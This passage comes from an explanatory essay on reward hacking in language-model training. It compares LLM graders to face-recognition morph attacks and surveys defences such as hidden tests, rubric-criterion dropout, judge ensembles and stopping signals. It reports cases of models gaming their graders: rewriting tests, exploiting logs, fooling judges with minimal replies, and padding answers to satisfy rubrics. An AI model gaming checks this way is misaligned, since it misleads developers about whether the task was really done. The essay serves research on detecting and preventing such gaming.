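A developer can check the judge on questions whose right answers are already known. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to see whether the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. If they were, the software reduced n, and the other half of the questions tested the new value. Compared with always picking from 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations. The gain across all 65 was less than one point because most combinations needed no limit on n.

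A rule that selects high-scoring answers less strictly did almost as well, so the check is mainly useful for identifying which reward model is failing and on which task. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the new measure did, scoring 0.97 against 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on ordinary material is therefore more useful than the record of face recognisers would suggest, at least when the search covers only 32 answers.

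A reference answer lets a grader check only what the answer records. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that checks that compare only final answers also accept correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. A developer who wants sound reasoning also needs to check the steps.

### Evidence the model cannot edit

Hidden tests that the grader runs itself are the equivalent of live enrolment for a programming task. A model that can change the tests is like an applicant who brings a photograph from home. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents raise their scores without doing the task.

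Hidden tests suit programming, the one area where Gui and colleagues found failures. A reward model can give a high score to a program that looks plausible but is incorrect, whereas running the program shows whether it gives the right outputs. The tests still have to cover the behaviour the developer cares about, and a program can pass them by handling the tested cases and little else.

There is no comparable check to run on medical advice or explanations. Yang and colleagues tried a weaker measure, hiding part of the rubric. At each training step, the software randomly drops some criteria from the reward, so the model cannot rely on any one of them. Similar criteria can defeat the purpose. If three criteria reward the same thing and the software drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. A second version therefore groups similar criteria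 and drops them together.

On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were randomly dropped at each step. Dropping criteria also helped in most of the other comparisons, but the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions at that setting. The method reduced the decline but did not prevent it. This is unsurprising, since Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random choices, the reward still favours the same answers as before. Also, unlike a hidden test, a hidden criterion produces no new evidence, because the grader still assesses only what the model wrote.

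### Several judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose three models each give an answer 5 points, and a shortcut raises one score to 9. The average rises to 6.3, but the lowest score is still 5, so a developer who uses the lowest score gives the shortcut no reward. If all three models share the weakness, the lowest score also rises to 9. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes pooling models with weights chosen on a small set of questions with reference answers, which would combine two of the defences.

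Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, but it rejected many of the credits that the weak grader gave. If it had been used as the grader in training, it would have removed much of the reward for gaming. The panel did less well on the medical model trained with the stronger grader. When the three judges compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

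About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The judges all had the same instructions, so adding more judges would not have changed the choice. A second recogniser failed to detect the rigid video faces for a similar reason. Graders also make independent errors less often than one might hope. The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

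### Retraining on known attacks

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also tested judges retrained to resist minimal replies. Their false positive rate was close to zero on all ten replies in the test. As with morph detectors, success against a known kind of attack is weak evidence that a judge will resist new kinds.

A developer can also retrain the reward model repeatedly as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to this case. If the developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score gains an extra

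βd log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd. The next gain of that size takes two more rounds, and the one after that takes four more. Each round needs new human judgements. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is less optimistic and argues that a judge and a model that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

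### Where the comparison with morphs breaks down

A morph only has to score above a threshold. If a gate accepts anything above 0.4, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 mainly gives the attacker some margin in case the live picture is poor. Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point, because it reinforces any answer that beats its group's average, however high that average is. In the main medical run by Yang and colleagues, the training reward reached 98% while the stronger judge's score was falling. A successful morph may therefore need much less optimization than a training run applies by default.

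A developer can choose when to stop optimizing against a grader, but a passport office has no such control over an attacker. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. A shrinking gap means the model has absorbed the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Even a perfect signal of this kind would miss faults in the rubric, because the panel uses the same rubric.

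A model in training also gets far more attempts than an applicant, who submits one photograph and learns little from a rejection. Yang and colleagues' model received scores for 16 answers to every question in a training step, over 600 steps. A model can find a weakness by trial and error and then use it in every later answer. This search has limits, as it did for image generators. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight runs, the model never exploited the planted fault, probably because it hardly ever produced the rewarded behaviour by chance.

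The last difference is whether the correct answer is known. Researchers know for certain who contributed to a morph, and they can often be as certain about an answer in mathematics or programming. For medical advice, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, which still leaves many disagreements. When judges prefer one answer with a rubric and the other without it, a developer has no equivalent of the contributors' photographs to check against and must decide how much accuracy and brevity to give up for completeness.
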